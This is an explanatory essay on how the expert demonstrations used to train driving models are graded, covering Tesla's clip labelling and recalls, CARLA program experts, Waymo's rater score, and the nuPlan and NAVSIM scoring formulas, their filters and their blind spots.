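Grading on this scale is feasible. If a labeller spent one minute on each clip (an invented figure), a million clips would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people. In a minute, a labeller can see whether a car took a bend smoothly, but may not be able to tell whether the driver had noticed the cyclist or was lucky that the cyclist stayed put. The car's outside cameras also don't show where the driver was looking.

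The grades also apply to clips rather than people, so "expert" in Tesla's case describes a few seconds of driving and doesn't reflect the driver's record. A customer who spends most of a trip looking at a phone can still contribute one well-handled junction. That may be acceptable for training, since the network learns to copy the driving at the junction and isn't trained on the rest of the trip.

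Musk's standard, an Uber driver's star rating, is also biased. Passengers award the stars, mostly for what they notice, such as a smooth, prompt and pleasant ride. A pedestrian who had to step back onto the kerb can't rate the driver. Of the four meanings of good driving, the stars best measure consideration for the passenger, and they are a poor measure of legality. A passenger in a hurry may well give five stars to a driver who rolls through stop signs.

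Tesla issued two recalls over driving behaviour that the US regulator, NHTSA, objected to. The first, in 2022, concerned the rolling-stop feature, which Tesla had designed deliberately. The second, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of Full Self-Driving. NHTSA found that the software could, in "certain rare circumstances", fail to come to a complete stop at a stop sign, drive straight on from a turn-only lane or respond inadequately to a change in the speed limit (Fortune, 2023). Tesla still relied mainly on written rules for city driving at the time, so neither recall is evidence of a network copying its demonstrators' bad habits. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, US road-safety officials were also studying in 2023 whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits that don't strictly follow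 the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

Elluswamy's figure for stop signs, from the live-streamed drive of August 2023, is less reliable than it sounds. Kothari gives it as 0.5% of humans actually stopping at stop signs, whereas Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives it as 0.5% of drivers coming to a complete standstill at *all* stop signs. Notebookcheck adds that Musk first put the figure at barely 5% and that his companion corrected him.

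The difference is large. Imagine a driver who stops fully at nine signs out of ten, with each stop independent of the others. The chance that this driver has a perfect record after 50 signs is

$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%. So if Tesla counted drivers who never missed a stop over some long period, its figure could be true even in a population that stops properly 90% of the time. If Tesla counted individual stops, 199 out of 200 were incomplete. The first reading would leave Tesla with plenty of lawful examples to train on, and the second would leave it with hardly any. Musk's statement that Tesla had to train the system specially to obey the sign fits the second reading better, but Tesla would have to publish the count to settle it.

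Business Insider reported in 2024 that people who prepared Tesla's training data described instructions to disregard some road signs. Their accounts are not established fact, but if they are accurate, the filter that was supposed to select better-than-average driving from customers sometimes let unlawful driving through on purpose. There is a case for doing so, since a car that obeys a misplaced or outdated sign can hold up or confuse the drivers behind it. But buyers can't see which signs Tesla has chosen to disregard.

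Reuters (2026) published the most detailed account in May, based on interviews with nine former labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. It mainly concerns clips of FSD driving the car, so the speeding and near-misses it describes are FSD's rather than the human demonstrators'. Labellers mark good and bad driving in these clips and pass problems to engineers. Five of the former labellers said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla added a more aggressive setting called "Mad Max". Another reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

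Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Nine people are a small share of the workforce, since the Utah office alone had about 300 people by the launch of Tesla's Austin robotaxi service in June 2025. Labellers also see only the clips that managers assign to them, so if Tesla sends them mostly problem cases, they can't tell how common failures are. Some of what they describe has independent support. Reuters notes that NHTSA is investigating dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and the 2023 recall had already mentioned speed limits. But the only evidence that speeding was given low priority is what the five labellers said.

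Their testimony doesn't establish where the speeding came from. The network may have copied it from customers who speed, but Tesla could also have decided to offer a more aggressive driving setting regardless of the training data. Either way, if the labellers are right, the people correcting the car's driving gave the speed limit little weight when judging good driving. Two large screens in the Utah office showed the miles driven between interventions (moments when the human driver takes over). A speeding car does well on that measure if the human driver is happy to speed.

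Four of the former employees also said that Tesla often started new labelling projects after news reports or social-media posts showed FSD making a mistake. One project followed a video in which light reflected from a passenger's watch had blinded a camera, and another followed reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings. Responding to public failures is sensible, but it favours hazards that somebody happened to film. Five labellers described rushed work, shifting priorities and a unit that struggled to keep staff because the job was monotonous and generally badly paid. Such conditions make it harder to keep grades consistent from month to month, although nobody has published a measurement of consistency at Tesla.

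Two employees recalled clips in which the customer took over at the last second because FSD had not recognized a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If Tesla trains on what the driver did next, the system learns how to handle the emergency from whichever customer was in the seat, startled and with perhaps a second to act. A labeller can check that the car missed the pedestrian, but it is much harder to judge from the clip whether a better driver would have braked earlier, or braked and steered.

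### Programs as experts

CARLA is an open-source simulator in which researchers build streets, traffic and accidents, and a program can produce demonstrations continuously without putting anyone at risk. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), the two popular sources of expert demonstrations in CARLA are a program called PDM-Lite and the ready-made dataset of the Bench2Drive benchmark, which a program called Think2Drive recorded.

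PDM-Lite drives by hand-written rules. It follows a planned route, predicts where nearby road users will be by assuming simple motion, and sets its speed with a formula from traffic research known as the Intelligent Driver Model. At the centre of that formula is a desired gap to whatever is ahead:

$$s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta v$ is how fast it is closing on the obstacle, $s_0$ is the gap it keeps at a standstill, $T$ is the time gap it is set to keep behind the car ahead, and $a$ and $b$ are its comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. The car eases off or brakes as the real gap approaches the desired one. For illustration, if a car is travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed, with a standstill gap of 2 metres, the desired gap is 17 metres when $T$ is 1.5 seconds and 7 metres when $T$ is half a second.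 An engineer chooses $T$, and every demonstration then has the resulting following distance in it, so a rule-based expert that tailgates does so because of one line in a settings file.

Think2Drive learned by reinforcement learning instead. It trained a network to predict how the simulated traffic would change, then practised driving inside those predictions.

Researchers call both programs experts because they score highly on CARLA's benchmarks. The usual measure is the driving score, which in its long-standing form is

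$$\text{driving score}=R\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, $n_j$ is the number of times it commits an offence of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for that offence. CARLA's public leaderboard has used a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route after hitting one pedestrian therefore scores 50. A car that finishes after running four stop signs, with no collision, scores 41. No road authority would rank those two drivers that way round. A program with a near-perfect score has committed hardly any offences of either kind, so the weights matter little at the very top, but they matter a good deal when researchers compare imperfect experts.

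Anyone can repeat the tests given to the programs, so in that respect their title of expert has a firmer basis than an instructor's or a Tesla customer's. But a test covers only what somebody programmed into it. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with one scenario each, so a program that does well on it is an expert only in the kinds of trouble its designers thought of. PDM-Lite's demonstrations have a similar limit. Holtz and colleagues reused routes from earlier projects, which had cut CARLA's long routes into segments with one scenario each and repeated the segments with rare scenarios more often. This provides more examples of hazards that are rare in ordinary recordings, but only of those already in the simulator.

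PDM-Lite and Think2Drive are also privileged experts. They read the exact positions of other road users from the simulator's memory, whereas the network that copies them has to work from camera images. If a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, the program can slow down before any camera could have seen her. The network then has a recording in which the expert brakes for no visible reason, and it may connect the braking with the van, the bend or the colour of a shop front. A human demonstrator sees roughly what the cameras see, so this particular mismatch is smaller in L2D or in Tesla's clips. (Engineers can also change the expert so that it knows less, as in the LEAD project.)

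The mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results appears with program experts too. Holtz and colleagues trained several versions of a network on PDM-Lite's driving, varying how much visual detail reached the part that plans the path. Two versions had similar average errors against the expert's recorded paths, 1.45 and 1.43 metres, but the first successfully completed 36% of Bench2Drive's routes and the second 57%. Their best design, BevAD, reached 72.7% by imitation alone.

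Holtz and colleagues recorded new training data with PDM-Lite because the ready-made Bench2Drive recordings had "various known label bugs." They kept Bench2Drive's 220 routes as the test. A label can give the position and type of an object in the scene, or it can record part of what the expert did. A network trained on wrong object labels learns to misread the street. Wrong action labels are worse for imitation, because the network learns to copy something the expert never did, and the expert's benchmark score does not reflect the error.

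## How recorded human driving scores when it is graded

Waymo has asked trained raters to grade possible ways of driving through rare scenes, and two benchmarks, nuPlan and NAVSIM, score recorded drives by formula. The recorded driving gets less than full marks in all three. Some of the lost marks may reflect the driver's mistakes, but others come from the scoring itself, for example when a formula penalizes a person for being slower than a program that is given the position of every other car.

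### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras. People drove in some segments and Waymo's software drove in others, so any average over the whole dataset mixes human and automated driving, in proportions the paper doesn't give. Waymo released 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation, and withheld the endings of the other 1,505 for testing.

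Waymo's software searched its logs for eleven kinds of scene, using automatic labels for the road and everything on it, with some use of Google's Gemini model. The categories include construction zones, cyclists and cars that cut in. The "foreign object debris" category covers animals and furniture on the road, flooded roads, and roadside fires.

To check how selective this search was, Xu and colleagues ran it on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The software kept 6,888 miles (about 0.1%), and human reviewers kept 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Grades for these scenes therefore measure how a driver coped with unusual trouble. They are very weak evidence about the other 99.97% of the driving, where a habit such as rolling through stop signs would mostly show up.

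### From a critical moment to a grade

A labeller first watches the whole clip to understand what happened and what the right decision was. The labeller then picks a critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is clearly visible, and writes down why they chose it. Under the instructions, the car should already have begun to respond in this frame, such as by braking or starting to change lanes. Xu and colleagues say this avoids a bias from the car's earlier motion. The graded paths therefore start after the recorded driver has reacted, so a driver who noticed the hazard a second late doesn't lose points for the delay.

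A model such as Wayformer, which forecasts how road users will move, then generates up to 64 possible five-second paths from that moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. A rater chooses three of these. At least one must be a good response, and the others should show different ways of handling the scene, even if those are worse.

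Each of the three paths starts with 10 points, and the rater makes deductions under five headings.

| Criterion | What the rater checks | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses and other danger | 2 |
| Legality | Traffic law, including behaviour around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Whether the car responds promptly as events unfold | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Needless, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
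| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes and overreaction to distant road users | 1 |

The deductions add up, so a path with one fault under every heading gets 2 points. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. Read literally, the scoring rules give 8 points to a path that ends in a collision but has no other fault, the same as a path with one needless touch of the brakes and one hesitation. Raters may well be stricter in practice. The headings cover safety, legality and some parts of skill, but not consideration for other people.

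The raters also know things the driver could not. Their software shows them the full 20 seconds and lets them check each candidate path against what the other road users went on to do. This makes collisions easy to spot, but it can also lead to what psychologists call hindsight bias. If a cyclist wobbles near a parked car and then rides straight on, a rater who knows that the cyclist stayed upright may deduct a point from the path that braked and nothing from the path that drove past at full speed. Braking may still have been the better choice given the information available at the time. The other road users' recorded movements were also partly responses to what the Waymo car did, so a driver who gave way to it might have acted differently if it had followed the candidate path.

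Raters can also grade only what the model proposed. The best response to smoke across the road might be to stop and turn round, but a rater can't give that 10 points if the model didn't propose it.

Xu and colleagues don't report how often two raters agreed. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an 8 differs reliably from a 9, or whether a second rater would have ranked the three paths the same way.

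### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo uses the graded paths to score new ones. A model proposes its own five-second path, and the Rater Feedback Score depends on how close that path comes to one the raters liked. Around each graded path is a rectangular zone of tolerance. A proposed path inside the zone gets the graded path's full score, and outside it the score falls quickly:

$$\text{score}=s\times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right)}$$

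Here $s$ is the rater's score for the graded path. $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ is how far the proposed path is ahead of or behind the graded one, and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ is how far it is to one side. The tolerances, $\tau_{\text{long}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$, depend on the speed at the start of the graded path. At 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or more, they are 4.0 metres lengthwise and 1.0 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink as the speed drops, reaching half these values below 1.4 metres per second.

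The computer makes this calculation for all three graded paths and keeps the best result. It does this at three seconds and at five seconds, then averages the two results. If the average is below 4, it raises it to 4.

Take a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more whose path is level lengthwise with a 10-point path but 1.2 metres to one side after three seconds. The sideways error is 1.2 times the tolerance, so the score is

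$$10\times 0.1^{\,1.2-1}=10\times 0.1^{0.2}\approx 6.3$$

After five seconds it is 1.8 metres to the side, which is exactly the tolerance, so it gets the full 10. The average is 8.15.

The car lost 1.85 points for being 20 centimetres outside the zone at one of the two checks, nearly as much as a rater deducts for a safety fault. At walking pace, the same errors are 2.4 and 2 times the tolerance, so the two scores are about 0.4 and 1, and the minimum raises the final score to 4. A path that goes the wrong way at a junction also gets 4, and so does a sensible path that resembles none of the three graded examples. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the raters had graded paths that stayed in the lane and a path that changed lanes. The model's path went quickly through the ungraded space between them and received the minimum.

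Waymo had good reasons to want a new measure for rare scenes. The usual one, average displacement error, is the average distance between the model's path and the logged path, so a safe path scores poorly if it passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the logged one. Formulas that check for collisions need an exact position for every object, which is hard to supply for a flock of birds. They also tend to penalize leaving the road and braking hard, either of which may be the right response when a scooter falls over in front of the car.

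The new score is only loosely related to the distance from the log. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge, Xu and colleagues found a "mild positive correlation" between performance on the two measures. WayNet had one of the smallest average errors, 2.8 metres, but ranked below most other entries on the raters' score. HMVLM had a larger error than many entries but ranked near the top on that score. So a path can be close to what the driver did without being close to what the raters preferred. That doesn't prove that the drivers chose badly, because the distance measure also penalizes harmless differences, such as setting off slightly sooner.

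Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that the score tracks driving ability. Their basic model scored 7.14 on an internal test. The score rose to 7.22 with training on rare scenes, 7.30 when they added more cameras, and 7.39 when the model could sample several answers. All three changes ought to help, but the test didn't compare the scores with crashes or with how the models drove in closed loop.

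### What the logged drive scores

The path the car actually took may not be among the three that the raters graded, but the formula can still score it. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) scored the logged paths for the 479 validation segments, and the average was 8.13 on the scale from 4 to 10. Their own model averaged 8.12 before any training on the raters' grades.

Rowe and colleagues call the logged paths the "expert ground truth", although those paths lost almost two points on average. A logged path can lose points in several ways. It may match a path that the raters marked down, which means they disliked what the driver did or something very close to it. It may match the best of the three paths when even that one scored less than 10 (the lowest score of any top-ranked path was 6). Or it may be far from all three because the driver did something that the model never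 proposed or the rater didn't pick.

Either of these could produce an average of about 8. If 69 logs out of 100 matched a 10-point path and the other 31 resembled nothing the raters had graded, the average would be 8.14. If every log matched a path with a single safety fault, it would be 8. In the first case, the problem would mostly be the choice of paths, while in the second, the drivers would have made a serious mistake in every scene. Waymo could find out which is nearer the truth by having its raters grade the logged paths directly.

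The near tie between the model and the log is also weak evidence that the model drives as well as the recorded driver. If scores typically varied by 2 points from scene to scene (an invented figure), chance alone would move an average over 479 scenes by about 0.09, nine times the difference between the two. The model also chose a path only once per scene and never had to deal with the results. Even a version trained only on ordinary Japanese driving, with no Waymo recordings, averaged 7.74. General-purpose models with no driving training averaged about 5.5, so the score does separate very poor planning from reasonable planning, but it is less clear how well it separates good drivers from very good ones.

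### The same drive scores 100, 94 or 80 on nuPlan

nuPlan scores driving with formulas instead of raters. Its closed-loop score, out of 100, combines a weighted average with a set of penalties. The average covers progress along the route, the time left before a possible collision, comfort and obedience to the speed limit. The penalties, for collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or not getting anywhere, usually reduce the score for a scene to zero.

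In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) scored the recorded human drives and a range of planners this way, using 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. The table compares the human recordings with two of the team's planners and with the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that also controls PDM-Lite's speed.

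| Who drives | Open-loop score | Closed loop, traffic replays the log | Closed loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| PDM-Closed (written rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |

The human path in the top row is the same in all three columns. Its open-loop score compares the recording with itself, so it is always 100, even for a dangerous drive.

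The score of 94 is harder to interpret. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the simulator's steering controller, which sometimes lets the simulated car drift off its intended path, so it can do something the real car never did. Some of the missing points may also be for real speeding or following too closely, but the total doesn't show how many.

The recorded driving is the same in both tests, so the drop from 94 to 80 comes from the change in the surrounding traffic. In the reactive test, simulated cars follow the centre of their lanes and adjust their speed by formula, and the recorded path can't adapt to them. If a driver pulled out because another driver had slowed to let her in, the recorded car will still pull out when the simulated car hasn't slowed, whereas a human driver would notice and wait.

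PDM-Closed's score of 92 in reactive traffic therefore doesn't show that it drives better than people. It also has two advantages over them. It reads other road users' positions from the simulator, as PDM-Lite does, and it chooses its path with a scoring function much like the one nuPlan later uses to grade its driving. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 short paths, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the highest-scoring one. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

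nuPlan's creators recognize the problem. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), their account of the benchmark, warns that planners that merely avoid collisions and stay on the road may score better than planners that try to drive like people. It calls for more detailed measures that can tell the two kinds of driving apart.

### Where the human loses five points on NAVSIM

Dauner and several of the same colleagues went on to build NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that work from camera images. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives human driving a score of 94.8 out of 100. A planner sees a real scene and commits to a four-second path, a simulated controller follows it, and the other road users replay the log. The score for each scene is

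$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car always keeps a minimum time to collision, and C measures whether its acceleration stays within comfort limits.

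The human drivers scored 100% on collisions, road-keeping and time to collision, 99.9% on comfort and 87.5% on progress. Putting those averages into the formula gives

$$1\times1\times\frac{5\times0.875+5\times1+2\times0.999}{12}\approx0.948$$

So nearly all of the missing five points are for lack of progress. NAVSIM measures progress against what PDM-Closed could have achieved in the same scene, given the exact position of everything in it. A driver who slows beside a parked van in case someone steps out will lose points because PDM-Closed has data showing that nobody is there and doesn't need to slow down. Unless the driver was dawdling, the shortfall reflects the metric more than the driving.

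The three perfect results are no more informative, because the researchers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8 before testing. A driver who failed the time-to-collision check could score at most 7/12, or 0.58, and one who hit something or left the road would score even lower. The filter removed all of those drives, so 100% was the only possible result. It also removed drivers who passed every check but made less than 52% of the program's progress.

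NAVSIM's labels contain errors, and a badly drawn box around a parked car can make a safe drive look like a collision. Filtering out scenes with low human scores gets rid of many such errors and ensures that each remaining scene has an acceptable solution, but it would also remove a scene in which the driver really did tailgate or cut someone off. Human drivers scored 91 on the unfiltered data, and *NAVSIM* doesn't break down the missing nine points into bad labels, slow progress and bad driving. The filter also removed scenes that were too easy, in which holding the same speed and direction scored above 0.8. The human average rose from 91 to 95 even though the remaining scenes were harder.

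A path that looks worse than the human's can also score higher. In an example from *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a learned planner proposed a visibly wobbling path and scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878 in the same scene. Under the formula, a path that failed any check other than progress could not score as high as either of these. The whole difference therefore comes from progress, which works out to about 95% for the wobbling path and 71% for the human.

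NAVSIM did not penalize the wobble because it checks comfort only after the simulated controller has followed the path, and the controller smooths out much of the wobble. When Zhu and colleagues straightened that planner's paths, removing at least 70% of the variation in heading, the average score changed by less than 0.01. The comfort limits are also so loose that only 0.14% of all the paths they tested failed them, which makes the human drivers' 99.9% for comfort less impressive.

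NAVSIM's original formula also gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were almost identical in every scored respect, except that one path in each pair went against the direction of traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score was about 0.00002. Neither NAVSIM's original score nor nuPlan's counts whether a driver obeys stop signs and traffic lights. A recorded driver could run a red light and roll through every stop sign without losing a point, as long as nothing was in the way. The human scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show how lawfully the recorded drivers drove.

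### Cancelling a penalty when the human earned it too

The second version of NAVSIM adds penalties for running red lights and driving the wrong way, which creates a new difficulty: the recorded drivers sometimes incur them. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, solve it by cancelling a penalty whenever the human driver in the same scene incurred it too. For each check $m$, as *CLOVER* (2026) sets the rule out,

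$$\text{filter}_m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(\text{human})=0\\ m(\text{planner}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the human driver failed a check outright in a scene, every planner automatically passes that check in that scene. The scene stays in the benchmark, and planners can still lose points on the other checks.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons. The labels may be wrong, in which case the human didn't commit the violation. Or the human may have broken the rule for good reason, such as crossing briefly into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. In the second case, a formula without the filter would penalise a planner for the same sensible manoeuvre and, on that check, reward one that waited behind the obstacle.

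The scoring rule assumes that when a recorded driver breaks a traffic rule, either the label or the traffic rule is wrong, never the driver. It also assumes that the driver's reason for breaking the traffic rule applies to whatever the planner does. Suppose a driver crosses a junction half a second after the light turns red, and the planner crosses it three seconds after. Both fail the same check, so the planner isn't penalized, even though cross traffic may be moving by then. A planner that stops at the light gets no extra credit on that check for driving better than the human.

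The effect would be greatest for habits that most drivers share. NAVSIM's second version still doesn't score stop signs. If it did, and if only one recorded stop in 200 was complete, which is one reading of Elluswamy's figure for Tesla's data, the filter would cancel the penalty for rolling through a stop sign in 199 of every 200 scenes.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could hide important failures, because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". But the benchmark also tests planners on artificial scenes, which show the view from places near the human's path where the recorded car never went. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter doesn't apply to those scenes, so planners are penalized for every violation in them.

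In the original scenes, the filter turns any check that the human driver failed outright into a pass, so the driver can lose points mainly for partial failures and slow progress. A high human score under this rule would not be evidence of good driving. But the cancelled penalties would be a useful starting point for an audit, because each one marks a moment when the recorded driver appears to have broken a rule. A reviewer could watch the clip and decide whether the cause was a bad label, a justified manoeuvre or a mistake. Cao and colleagues leave refinements of the filter to future work.

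Reviewers would still need a way to decide which violations are justified. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou et al., 2021) asked annotators to compare pairs of drives through the same traffic scene and say which they preferred. It then tested how well those preferences could be predicted from how much each drive broke a set of written driving rules. If people consistently prefer the drive that breaks a rule, the rule may need an exception or a lower priority, whereas a consistent preference for the drive that keeps it strengthens the case for blaming the driver. The method measures what people find reasonable when they watch a scene, so annotators who roll through stop signs themselves may see little wrong with a driver who does the same.

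## Training experiments that change the expert

To learn how a demonstrator affects the car that copies it, researchers have to change the demonstrator, keep the rest of the training the same and measure how the resulting car drives. Grading the recorded drives isn't enough, because a drive's grade doesn't show how harmful or useful it is to copy. In one of the clearest experiments of this kind, changing the demonstrator hardly affected its own score, but the model that copied it scored about 50% higher on long routes.

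### An expert that knows no more than the learner

For that experiment, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) rewrote PDM-Lite, the privileged expert from the CARLA simulator, to rely less on information the learner can't sense. The new version, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards even when it hasn't predicted a collision, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path.

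The team trained the same network on recordings from each program, with equal amounts of data from the same places, then let it drive in closed loop. On 36 routes of about two kilometres, its average driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, about 150 metres each, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The driving score multiplies penalties, so a fault that occurs about once a kilometre lowers the score much more on a long route.

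The two programs themselves scored 97.0 and 96.8 on the short routes, and both scored 73 on the long ones. These scores gave no reason to prefer LEAD as a demonstrator.

A program can teach a learner unsafe habits if it has information the learner lacks. In an invented example, a pedestrian stands behind one parked van in every 100. A program that can detect her passes 99 vans at 10 metres per second and the hundredth at 2. The vans all look alike to a camera, so a model trained on squared error passes every van at the average speed, 9.92 metres per second. A careful person who couldn't see behind the vans might pass them all at 6, but the program never demonstrated that because it could always detect whether a pedestrian was there.

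The other way is for the program to know something more precisely than the learner can. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres away and the program knows that its speed is 15 metres per second. The car will arrive in 4 seconds, and turning across its path takes 3.5, so the program goes. The learner learns to accept half-second margins too, but it has to judge speed from images. If it mistakes 18 metres per second for 15, the oncoming car arrives after 3.3 seconds and hits it before it finishes turning. In both examples the demonstrator drives safely given what it knows, so testing the demonstrator wouldn't reveal the problem.

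The experiment doesn't fully rule out a simpler explanation, which is that LEAD is a more careful driver. LEAD finished 96.6% of the short routes without an offence, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite, but on the long routes it covered only 93% of the distance, compared with 100% for PDM-Lite. The gain of 11.5 points reflects all the changes to the program, so some of it may come from copying a driver that slows down in the rain, regardless of what that driver can see.

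Changing the expert also closed only part of the gap between learner and demonstrator. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the network better route information, more data, more sensors and a larger image-processing stage, which raised its score on the long routes to 62. But in a town missing from the training data, it scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the measure, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5.

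Pre-training on LEAD's simulated scenes also improved scores on real recordings, including Waymo's rater-based score, which rose from 7.51 to 7.76. But this pre-training used only the labels for what was in the images. The team left out the program's driving because its style differs from the human drivers' style, so the improvement isn't evidence that LEAD's driving suits real streets. They say it remains open whether the same approach would work with human demonstrators.

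### A human expert and a learner with a narrow view

Researchers can't remove knowledge from a person who has already driven, but they can limit what the learner receives. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) began *IGDrivSim* with a maze experiment. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the learner could detect the goal only when it was close. Copying failed because the learner needed to search and the demonstrator never did. When the demonstrator had the same narrow view as the learner, it searched too, and the learner quickly achieved the best possible result by copying it.

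They then used human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each model controlled the recorded car, but no other road users, in a closed-loop simulator test. One version of each model only copied the human driver. The other also lost a point for each time step in which it overlapped another vehicle or was off the road. The table gives the share of 44,097 test scenes with at least one such event.

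| What the model could detect | Collision, copying only | Collision, with penalty | Off road, copying only | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the log | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Everything, with noise of about 3 m in its own position | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Vehicles, each hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Everything within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
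| Everything within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A 120-degree cone reaching 4 m | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The penalty helped a little in nearly every case. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to the difference between what people perceive and what the model receives. If they are right, the penalty should help more as the view narrows. When the model can detect only what is within 4 metres, the penalty does help more with staying on the road, with an improvement of 2.9 percentage points compared with 1.1 for the full view. But it helps less with avoiding collisions, with almost no improvement at 4 metres compared with 1.1 points for the full view.

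The narrow views also raised the collision rate by only about two points. That is surprisingly little, because a driver who could see only four metres, less than the length of many cars, would hit things constantly. Even a model that could detect everything collided in more than a fifth of the scenes, so the results may reflect weaknesses shared by all these models more than the effects of limited sight. The maze experiment is better evidence that the demonstrator and the learner should have the same information, though moving through a maze is very different from driving on a road.

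Lu and colleagues at Waymo had already combined imitation with penalties in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, which Grislain and colleagues cite as showing that rewards can improve on copying alone. The penalties introduce a standard that doesn't come from the demonstrator. In IGDrivSim, that standard is only to avoid touching other vehicles and to stay on the road. A model could tailgate or roll through every stop sign without being penalized, so its following distance and its behavior at stop signs would still depend on the human recordings.

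Grislain and colleagues cut the recordings from 487,002 scenes to 152,808 before training, keeping scenes where the car's path crossed another road user's and the car wasn't nearly stationary. They did not select for how well the person drove. A direct test of driver quality would train one model on better human drivers and another on worse ones, similar to the comparison Belkhale and colleagues made with the robot arm and the square nut. Neither *IGDrivSim* nor *LEAD* makes that comparison for driving.

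### Two experts for places where nobody drove

Recordings of human driving rarely show a car that has drifted half out of its lane, so researchers have to invent the right response. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. The researchers rebuilt recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes that can be viewed from new positions, moved the car up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres sideways from its recorded position, and had a "pseudo-expert" supply the next few seconds of driving.

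The recovery-based expert searches a library of human paths for one that would bring the car back to where the recorded driver ended up. The planner-based expert is PDM-Closed, the rule-based program that did so well on nuPlan, and it doesn't have to return to the human's path.

Every model that Tian and colleagues trained did better with planner-based examples than with recovery-based ones once there were enough simulated examples. The human-like recoveries had an advantage only when there was little simulated data, and their results levelled off sooner and at a lower score. Tian and colleagues conclude that a pseudo-expert should explore, because one that always returns to the same recorded drive eventually adds nothing new to the training data.

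The test favours the planner, however. Tian and colleagues measured success with NAVSIM's second version, and PDM-Closed picks its paths with a formula much like the one NAVSIM uses for grading. The experiment therefore shows which expert better prepares a model for that formula. Human raters might have preferred the more cautious recoveries.

The test also falls between open and closed loop, because the model proposes separate paths in real and artificial scenes and never drives continuously. *SIMSCALE* calls it closed-loop, while *LEAD* groups it with open-loop benchmarks.

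Averaging limited LTF, which predicts a single path. Its score began to fall once there was as much simulated data as real data. DiffusionDrive, a model of similar size that can represent several possible paths, kept improving. Tian and colleagues think the simulated examples included several good answers to nearly the same scene, which is the same problem as the mattress in the road. Whether a planner-based expert is a good demonstrator can therefore depend on the network being trained.

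The team also trained a third model, GTRS-Dense, with and without the pseudo-expert. This model rates a long list of candidate paths, so it can learn from NAVSIM's scores without being shown a correct path. The smaller version scored 46.1 with the pseudo-expert and 45.9 without it (46.9 in another of the paper's tables). The larger version scored 47.7 with it and 48.0 without it. These differences are too small to favour either method.

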